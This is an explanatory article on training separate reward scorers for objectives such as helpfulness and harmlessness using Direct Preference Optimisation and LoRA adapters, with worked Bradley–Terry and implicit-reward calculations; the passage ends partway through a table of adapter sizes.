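# Training objective-specific reward scorers with Direct Preference Optimisation and low-rank adapters

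## Scoring one objective at a time

A reward scorer is a function that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a number, which is higher for better responses. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several drafts, sort training data and train the models themselves. Many scorers rate a response overall, but an objective-specific scorer rates one quality, or objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy. A developer who cares about several objectives trains a scorer for each, and two techniques reduce the resources this takes. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses so that its own probabilities can serve as the score. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) stores the changes training makes to the model for each objective in a small file that attaches to a shared model.

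### Probabilities and preference pairs

A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, as Liu, Fang and colleagues set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

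$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, T its length in tokens, and π the policy, meaning the language model that generates responses. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, which makes the product vanishingly small, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead (the natural logarithm of 0.09 is about −2.41). The sum measures how likely the model is to write the response, not how good it is. A common misconception can be more probable than the correct answer, and long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones because more factors below one are multiplied together.

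Information about quality has to come from elsewhere, usually from preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). In the standard procedure that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the developer samples two responses from a model already trained to follow instructions, and human labellers say which they prefer. The labels can also come from known correct answers or from another language model acting as judge. Labellers find it easier to compare two responses than to score each one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons are often more reliable too.

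They are still judgements, which people make under particular instructions and often under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating them as ground truth. People can also disagree substantially. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected about 360,000 comparisons for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness. Their crowdworkers agreed on which response was more helpful 62.39% of the time, and on which was more harmless 60.91% of the time.

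### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores, most work relies on an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

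Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that labellers will pick the first response about 82% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, because only the gap matters. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no predictions, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 2.0 on one prompt and 1.0 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better, and comparisons alone give no basis for a rule such as "reject everything below zero". Ji and colleagues wanted a meaningful zero point for their harmlessness scorer and had to train it in separately, using labels that marked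 each response as safe or unsafe. The sign of the score then matched the label for 95.62% of the test responses.

Fitting the model means finding scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss to minimise for each pair is −log σ(margin), where the margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. With a margin of 1.5, the loss is 0.20. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the margin would be −1.5 and the loss 1.70. This is logistic regression applied to differences between scores.

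The size of each correction is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.18 at a margin of 1.5, 0.5 at zero and 0.82 at −1.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens this to a built-in search for hard examples, since a pair hardly changes the weights once it has a large positive margin. The largest corrections come from pairs that the scorer ranks opposite to their labels, and mislabelled pairs are often among them.

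### The reward model with a scoring head

Developers usually build a scorer from a trained language model. They replace the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, with a scoring head, a linear layer that outputs a single number. The network processes the prompt and response in one pass, and the score is the number at the final token, where the internal state can draw on the whole text. In training, the model scores both responses in a pair, the Bradley–Terry loss compares the two scores, and the optimiser adjusts the weights. Papers call the result an explicit reward model.

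A recent large example is the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which began as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on human preference pairs in batches of 256 with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and found that one pass over the data worked better than several. One pass is the usual practice, but when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a large set of reward models in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for such models, eight of the best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

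The starting model also matters a good deal. In the same experiments, scorers built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct did better on mathematics than scorers ten times their size built on Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, in line with Qwen's own strength in the subject.

### Ranking accuracy

Scorers are usually tested on ranking accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the scorer rates the chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Ji and colleagues held back a tenth of their data and measured 78.13% for the helpfulness scorer and 74.37% for the harmlessness scorer. The agreement rates above come from a later, larger release of the dataset than the one they used, so those rates are not a strict ceiling on these accuracies. They are still a reason for caution about small gains, because a scorer can gain a few points by matching the habits of particular labellers.

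Accuracies from different benchmarks are rarely comparable. *RewardBench 2* sets one correct response against three wrong ones for most of its test items, so guessing scores 25% on those items, compared with 50% when there are only two responses. An average can also hide large differences between domains. The top scorer in the paper's table averaged 84.1% over six domains, but scored 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on following precise instructions (for example, to answer without using a certain letter).

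Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the margin. A pair counts as correct whether the chosen response scores higher by 0.01 or by 5, although under the Bradley–Terry model the first margin implies about a 50% chance that the chosen response is preferred and the second about 99%. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends also checking calibration, which means testing whether responses with a predicted 80% chance of being preferred are preferred about 80% of the time.

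### What a scorer is for

The simplest use of a scorer is to rank candidates. A policy writes several responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. This is called best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues tried it with 113 reward models and 16 candidates per prompt. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected, so ranking accuracy is a good guide for this purpose.

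A scorer can also label new pairs. The developer samples new responses, scores them, and treats the higher-scoring one as chosen. This produces training data without further human work, but any errors the scorer makes end up in the data. Scores can also be used to filter existing data, keeping only high-scoring examples, or to guide generation. To guide generation, the system proposes several continuations of a partial response, scores each, and continues from the best. Because the scorer was trained on pairs of complete responses, it may not rank partial ones as accurately.

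The most demanding use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the score as the reward. Training makes the policy's high-scoring responses more probable, while a penalty discourages the policy from drifting from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of it from the start of training. Ranking accuracy is a weaker guide to how well a scorer will work here. Malik and colleagues ran this kind of training with 17 reward models. Among those that shared the policy's starting model and training prompts, models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Reward models built from a different starting model often failed to improve the policy at all, including some with top benchmark scores.

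### Why keep objectives apart

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) observes that RLHF commonly trains one reward model to cover all objectives, including both helpfulness and harmlessness. These two can conflict. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. An accurate, step-by-step answer is helpful, because it does what the user wanted, but it is also extremely harmful. A labeller who has to give one verdict must decide how to weigh the two objectives, and the label doesn't record how they did so.

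Suppose a developer has three replies to that request: the full procedure, a general account of the drug and its dangers, and a flat refusal. Labellers judging helpfulness rank them in that order, and those judging harmlessness rank them in reverse. If the developer pools equal numbers of both kinds of label, each reply wins half its comparisons, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for all three are identical. If 60% of the labels concern helpfulness, the full procedure scores highest. The mix of labels therefore determines the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, even if nobody intended it to.

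Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result that when something that influenced the labels is hidden from the scorer, such as the objective the labeller had in mind, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda count. This measure, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is a response's average probability of beating another response from the pool. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the rule favours answers with broad, moderate support over answers that some people strongly want and others strongly oppose. That may be a sensible compromise on matters of style, but it is a poor way to decide whether to provide a drug recipe.

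Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the pairs are labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained one scorer on each half and a third on both. They then gave each scorer pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful output. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

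| Training pairs | Harmful response scored higher | Ranking accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled scorer loses some accuracy on helpfulness and still rates the harmful response higher in a quarter of cases. The harmlessness scorer almost never makes that mistake, but it does no better than chance on helpfulness, so it is useful only alongside the other one.

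With separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the developer can apply rules that an average would not allow. A response that scores +3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness has the same average as a bland response that scores zero on both. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers score helpfulness and safety separately and give truly unsafe content a reward of zero, however helpful it is. Separate scores also let the developer weight the objectives differently for different users without new labels, an advantage that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stress in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*.

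The evidence that scoring objectives separately improves the final policy is weaker. Ji and colleagues compared a policy trained on separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores with one trained on a single composite ranking. GPT-4 preferred the separate-score policy to the original model in 85.57% of cases for helpfulness and 82.57% for harmlessness, against 65.07% and 68.64% for the composite-ranking policy. But the two runs used different training algorithms as well as different labels, so the gap cannot be attributed to the labels alone. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also reports a better balance between safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals with split rewards than with one general preference score.

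The most obvious drawback of separate scorers is that someone must record which objective each label concerns. For data without this record, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a scorer that outputs a range of possible values instead of one number. Ranking responses by the low end of that range cut the share of harmful preferences to 13.4% on the pooled data, still well above the harmlessness scorer's 3.7%.

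Even a single objective contains hidden disagreement. Helpfulness in *BeaverTails* covers quality, clarity and relevance, and a preference label does not record which of them decided the matter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of Bradley–Terry training. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated the share of variation in value that the response itself accounts for, with the rest due to hidden influences. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for the pooled data. Separating the objectives therefore removes much of the conflict but leaves some within each one.

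### Where DPO and LoRA come in

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The trained policy still provides a score for each response, called the implicit reward: a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference model's. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) therefore treats the trained policy as a reward model, one that needs no scoring head. LoRA is a more general technique, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021 to reduce the resources needed to adapt a large model. It freezes the base model's weights and trains only pairs of small matrices, together called an adapter, so each objective can have its own adapter on one shared base model. DPO and LoRA work well together because the base model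 without its adapter can act as the reference model, and the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the saving in memory as its reason for combining them. Neither technique requires the other. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a reward model with LoRA, and *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a set of adapters that each have their own scoring head.

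## How DPO turns a language model into a scorer

DPO starts from the same problem as RLHF, which is to find the policy that earns the highest reward without moving too far from the reference model. Earlier work had shown that this problem has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that solution to give the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. A developer can therefore fit the probabilities directly to preference pairs and then compute a score from them.

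### Reward minus a penalty

For a given prompt x, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over responses y that the policy generates. The first term is the reward, and the second is the penalty for differing from the reference model. The difference between the two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, or log-ratio. If β is 0.1 and a response is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty for that response is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 units of reward. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two models are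 identical and positive otherwise.

Without the penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring response all the probability. With it, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), which gives more weight to responses with higher rewards, and then divides by the partition function Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

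The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. By the definition of π\*, that quantity equals log(π/π\*) − log Z(x), so its average is the KL divergence between π and π\* minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so the minimum occurs where the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

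| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The best policy barely differs from the reference model when β is 1, but when β is 0.1, response C goes from the least probable to the most probable.

This calculation is impossible for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens. RLHF therefore approaches the best policy by trial and error.

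### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In RLHF, the developer starts with a reward and searches for the policy that is optimal for it. DPO uses the equation in reverse to find a reward for which a given policy is optimal.

The first term on the right is easy to compute, since it needs only the probabilities that two models give to one response. The second term still contains Z(x), but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains of each reward is the implicit reward,

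$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where θ stands for the weights in training. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one (w for "win", l for "lose"), the DPO loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the same loss that trains a reward model with a scoring head, except that the implicit reward replaces the head's output. Training needs no separate reward model and does not require the policy to generate text.

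### A worked example

In an example with β = 0.1 and one preference pair, the trained model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42, and the reference model gives it −45. The trained model gives the rejected response −51, and the reference model gives it −47.

| | Trained model | Reference model | Log-ratio | Score (× 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −45 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Rejected | −51 | −47 | −4 | −0.4 |

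Training has made the chosen response about 20 times (e³) as probable as before and the rejected one about 1/55 (e⁻⁴) as probable. The margin is 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7. The model therefore predicts that a labeller will prefer the chosen response with probability σ(0.7) = 0.668, and the loss is −log 0.668 = 0.403.

At the start of training, the policy is usually a copy of the reference model. Every log-ratio is then zero, so every response scores zero, every predicted preference is 50% and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. An initial loss far from 0.693 usually means something is wrong with the set-up, for instance that the two models process the text differently.

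DPO training already produces the scores. In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published, the function that computes the loss also returns β times the difference in log-probabilities for each response.

### What a training step changes

The gradient gives the direction in which training adjusts the weights. Writing m for the margin, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

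The optimiser moves against the gradient. The bracket therefore pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, and the factor in front sets the size of the push. In the example, σ(−0.7) is 0.332, so the factor is 0.033. It was 0.05 at the start of training, and it would be 0.088 for a pair that the model ranked wrongly by a margin of −2. (Anyone checking the derivation against the 2023 paper should use the main text, because the appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside σ.)

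The weighting by σ(−m) is important. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without it, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. When trained to summarise Reddit posts, that version produced gibberish, including a summary that repeats the word "when" dozens of times. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weighting the optimiser can keep improving its objective by pushing the probability of rejected responses towards zero, even if this damages the rest of the model. In DPO, as with a scoring head, a pair has little influence once its margin is large.

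The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall without the chosen response becoming more probable. In practice, both responses often become less probable.

### What β does

During training, β controls how far the probabilities have to move to fit the labels. To predict an 80% preference, the model needs a margin of log 4, or 1.39. The two log-ratios must differ by 13.9 to produce that margin when β is 0.1, but only by 2.8 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and say they did not meaningfully tune the value.

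After training, β only sets the scale of the scores. Scoring the pair above with β = 0.5 by mistake would give scores of +1.5 and −2.0 and a predicted preference of 97% instead of 67%. The ranking would stay the same, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Anyone who only ranks candidates can therefore leave β out. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), a method for weighting risky tokens during training, omits it from its definition of the score. Predicting probabilities or adding scores from several models requires the β used in training, so it should be stored with the adapter.

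### Scores token by token

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the implicit reward is one too:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Both models receive the same prompt and preceding tokens at each step. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, that token adds 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069 to the score, and a token whose probability has halved subtracts the same amount. Tokens to which both models assign the same probability add nothing. The prompt's own tokens are not scored, because the probabilities are those of the response given the prompt.

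The score is a sum over tokens, not an average, so it can depend on length. A long response has a low probability under both models, and subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of that effect. It does not remove changes introduced by training. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of nearly every token in formal prose by 0.02. With β = 0.1, this adds about 0.1 to the score of a 50-token formal response and about 1.0 to the score of a 500-token one. The gap of 0.9 corresponds to a predicted preference of 71% for the longer response, even if its content is no better. If the change were −0.02 per token, the longer response would score 0.9 lower.

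One remedy is to divide the score by the response's length. Liu and colleagues describe two related training methods, Rank Responses to align Human Feedback (RRHF) and Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), whose losses use the average log-probability per token. Dividing the scores of a model already trained with ordinary DPO is riskier, because the training fitted sums to the labels. For example, a response of 80 tokens with a score of 0.40 ranks above one of 30 tokens with a score of 0.30, but after division it ranks below, at 0.005 per token against 0.010. The difference between those averages also no longer gives the Bradley–Terry probability that the model learned.

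The individual terms look like a bonus, since they seem to show which parts of a response earned the score. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what they mean by deriving DPO again with each token as a separate decision. For an optimal policy,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here r_t is the reward for the token, and V_t is the expected total future reward, net of the penalty, under the best policy from the point just before the token. A token's term therefore includes any change in this value. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the response reaches "Sydney", the term for that token should be strongly negative, because the token commits the response to a wrong answer. This holds even if the labellers only judged complete responses.

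Adding up the terms cancels every intermediate value, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero, so the total is the sum of the token rewards minus the starting value. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so the starting value cancels just as β log Z(x) did.

Many different assignments of reward to tokens lead to the same optimal policy, so the term for a single token can't show how much comes from the token itself and how much from the change in prospects. The equation also describes an optimal policy, which a trained model only approximates.

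*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for crediting individual steps in long responses, suggests that preference training may produce this token-level information as a by-product. The measurements so far are less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots the token scores for a pair of responses and finds that DPO gives imprecise token-level preferences. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared the size of each token's score during training with its size at the end. The overall ordering of tokens gradually approached the final one, but the top 20% of tokens had only limited overlap with the final top 20%. The words a developer highlighted as "most important" would therefore depend on when training stopped. The total score has much better support than any single token's share of it, which is not very surprising, since the labels apply to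 whole responses and the loss uses only the totals.

### Why the score is not an absolute grade

The implicit reward has a property that the output of a scoring head lacks. For any prompt, the average of exp(score/β) over the reference model's responses is exactly 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\right]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1$$

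The reference probabilities cancel, leaving the trained model's probabilities, which add up to 1. Making some responses to a prompt more probable therefore makes others less probable, so the responses cannot all have high scores.

In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the true rewards were 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The implicit rewards of the best policy are −0.103, −0.003 and +0.097. Each is lower than the true reward by β log Z(x) = 0.103, so the differences between responses are unchanged.

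A score of zero therefore means that the trained model gives a response the same probability as the reference model does, not that the response is of acceptable quality. The average score over the reference model's own responses is zero if the two models are identical and negative otherwise. In the example, it is −0.033. Response B has a reward of 0.1, which is above the reference model's average of 0.07, yet its score is slightly negative.

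Comparing scores across prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose that on an easy prompt the reference model writes a good response, with a true reward of 0.2, 90% of the time and a useless one, with a reward of 0, otherwise. On a hard prompt it writes a mediocre response, with a reward of 0.1, 10% of the time and a useless one otherwise. With β = 0.1 and perfect training, the good response to the easy prompt scores +0.009 and the mediocre response to the hard prompt scores +0.084. The mediocre response scores higher because it is better than what the reference model usually writes for that prompt.

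The Bradley–Terry model does not fix this level, but DPO does. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward for a given reference model and β. The reference model's output probabilities determine which one, so the level gives no information about absolute quality.

Margins can be compared across prompts because Z(x) cancels out. On any prompt, a margin of 0.7 means a predicted probability of 66.8% that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

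### The same model as generator

The scorer is also a policy that can write responses. Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward shows how the two uses fit together:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}$$

The trained model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, so a developer can also sample from a helpfulness scorer and get responses that lean towards whatever the helpfulness labels favoured. A response can be highly probable because the reference model already favoured it, so the score in the equation depends on the reference model as well as the trained model's log-probability.

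The experiments in the 2023 paper all concern generation. In the most controlled one, GPT-2-large continued film reviews and the objective was positive sentiment. Rafailov and colleagues took 25,000 openings, sampled four continuations of each and used a sentiment classifier to pick the preferred one in each of the six pairs. Because the classifier defined the true reward, they could measure how much reward each method achieved at a given distance from the reference model. DPO achieved the most at every distance. It even beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, when PPO had direct access to the classifier.

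On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling setting. Human judges comparing the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. On a dialogue task, DPO did about as well as picking the best of 128 samples with a separate reward model. These results show that the implicit reward contained enough information to improve the policy, but they do not measure how accurately it ranks responses the model has not seen.

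Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the same models as generators and as scorers on the task of turning questions into database queries. They sampled several answers per question, ran the queries and paired an answer that returned the correct result with one that did not. When the answers contained only the query, DPO made 6 of 10 models worse at writing queries. When the answers also included step-by-step reasoning, all 10 improved. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct, for example, rose from 57.4% to 61.9% correct with the reasoning, but only from 58.8% to 59.0% without it. The reasoning also made the implicit reward better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so in this case at least, the same change improved both the generator and the scorer.

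The trained model can score the chosen response higher and still be more likely to generate the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training moves these to −56 and −53. The scores are +0.4 and −0.3, so the scorer ranks the pair correctly, with the same margin of 0.7 as before. But the trained model is still about 20 times as likely to generate the rejected response as the chosen one.

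*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses such cases and concludes that DPO matches RLHF only when the reference model is already good enough. The paper describes the problem correctly, but its conclusion goes too far. Its own equation for the RLHF optimum shows that RLHF also leaves the rejected response more probable in these cases, because the penalty for leaving the reference model outweighs the gain in reward. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and training is perfect, DPO reaches that same optimum. The paper's more practical concern is that DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so training may stall before the chosen response becomes the more probable one. This all matters to someone who wants to use the same adapter to write responses, but it is not a fault for someone who only wants scores, since a score is supposed to measure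 the change from the reference model.

### What "no loss of generality" requires

Rafailov and colleagues claim that replacing the scoring head with a ratio of probabilities loses no generality. They support this with a theorem that every reward function differs from the implicit reward of some policy only by a constant for each prompt. To prove it, they subtract β log Z(x) from an arbitrary reward function. By the equation for the reward given earlier, this leaves the implicit reward of that function's optimal policy.

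The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every possible response a probability above zero. Both conditions are easy to satisfy, since language models normally give every token some probability. The theorem also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, as if the model stored a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt. No real model is that flexible. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that a limited model learns the closest reward it can express, which may rank some responses in the wrong order even with unlimited clean data.

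The theorem leads to a good scorer only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and training finds the best fit from enough data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and RLHF with unlimited data and perfect training. Both reach the best policy when the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the optimal policy. If only one of these conditions holds, either method can perform better, depending on which condition fails. So although the form of the score allows any ranking of the responses to a prompt, the theorem does not guarantee that a particular model with a particular adapter will learn the right one.

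### What the 2023 paper left open

Of the questions Rafailov and colleagues raised at the end of their paper, the most important for a scorer is how well DPO works on inputs unlike its training data, compared with an explicit reward model. In their one early test, models trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO's. But this again tested the models' writing, and a policy may write acceptable summaries of news articles while its implicit reward scores summaries written by another model inaccurately.

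*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* also asks whether a DPO policy could label new responses for its own further training, a question taken up by later work on bootstrapping with implicit rewards. It also asks how over-optimisation appears when there is no separate reward model to exploit. The paper's dialogue model got slightly worse late in training, and the paper leaves open whether this was an example of over-optimisation.

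The largest model in the experiments had 6 billion parameters, so it was unclear whether the method would work for much larger ones. Liu and colleagues list Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mixtral among the models whose developers have used DPO, which largely settles the question for generation. The experiments also showed that GPT-4's verdicts depended on the wording of its prompt. With a simple prompt, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Its verdicts came closer to people's when the prompt also asked for concision.

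## How a low-rank adapter stores one objective

The implicit reward compares the probabilities of a trained model and a reference model. To score five objectives with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, a developer has to store five trained models and the reference model. LoRA replaces the five trained models with five small files.

### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights belong to its linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector, a list of numbers that represents a token at some stage of processing, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two smaller matrices:

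$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If the layer has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, but the rank r is small, often 8 or 16. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million entries, while A and B at rank 8 together have 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, and its adapter has rank 1. Let A be the row (1, 3, 0), B the column (2, 0, −1), and α/r equal 1. For the input (1, 1, 5), A gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 4. B turns this into (8, 0, −4), which the layer adds to its usual output. Whatever the input, the adapter can only add a multiple of (2, 0, −1). An adapter of rank 8 computes eight features of the input and adds a weighted sum of eight fixed vectors. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attributes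 this design to the hypothesis that the changes fine-tuning makes to a trained model are inherently low-rank.

The constant α sets the strength of the adapter. With α = 32 and r = 16, the multiplier α/r is 2. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why the formula divides by r. The product BA is a sum of r terms, each the product of a column of B and the matching row of A, and on average all of them change by the same amount in the first training step. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the first step has about the same effect at every rank.

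### Why every score starts at zero

Before training, the software fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model and every implicit reward is zero.

If A also started at zero, training could never begin, because the gradient for B is proportional to A and the gradient for A is proportional to B. With only B at zero, the first step changes B alone. Changes to A start to matter as B grows, and Thinking Machines Lab points out that the effective learning rate therefore rises during training.

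Some LoRA variants initialise the adapter differently. PiSSA, for example, moves the strongest components of the original matrix into the adapter and freezes the rest. The combined model still matches the original at the start of training, but switching the adapter off removes those components, so the remaining model is not a suitable reference for DPO.

With the standard initialisation, the score measures only what the adapter has changed, and the adapter file contains everything the scorer has learned about its objective. The adapter needs the exact base model it was trained on, because adding the same A and B to different weights changes the probabilities differently. Developers should therefore record the base model's version and β with the adapter.

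### How large an adapter is

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8.03 billion parameters, has 32 blocks with seven linear layers each. Four of these belong to the attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, and three to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An adapter needs r × (d_in + d_out) parameters per layer:

| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Parameters at rank 8 |
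|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 40,960 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 40,960 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
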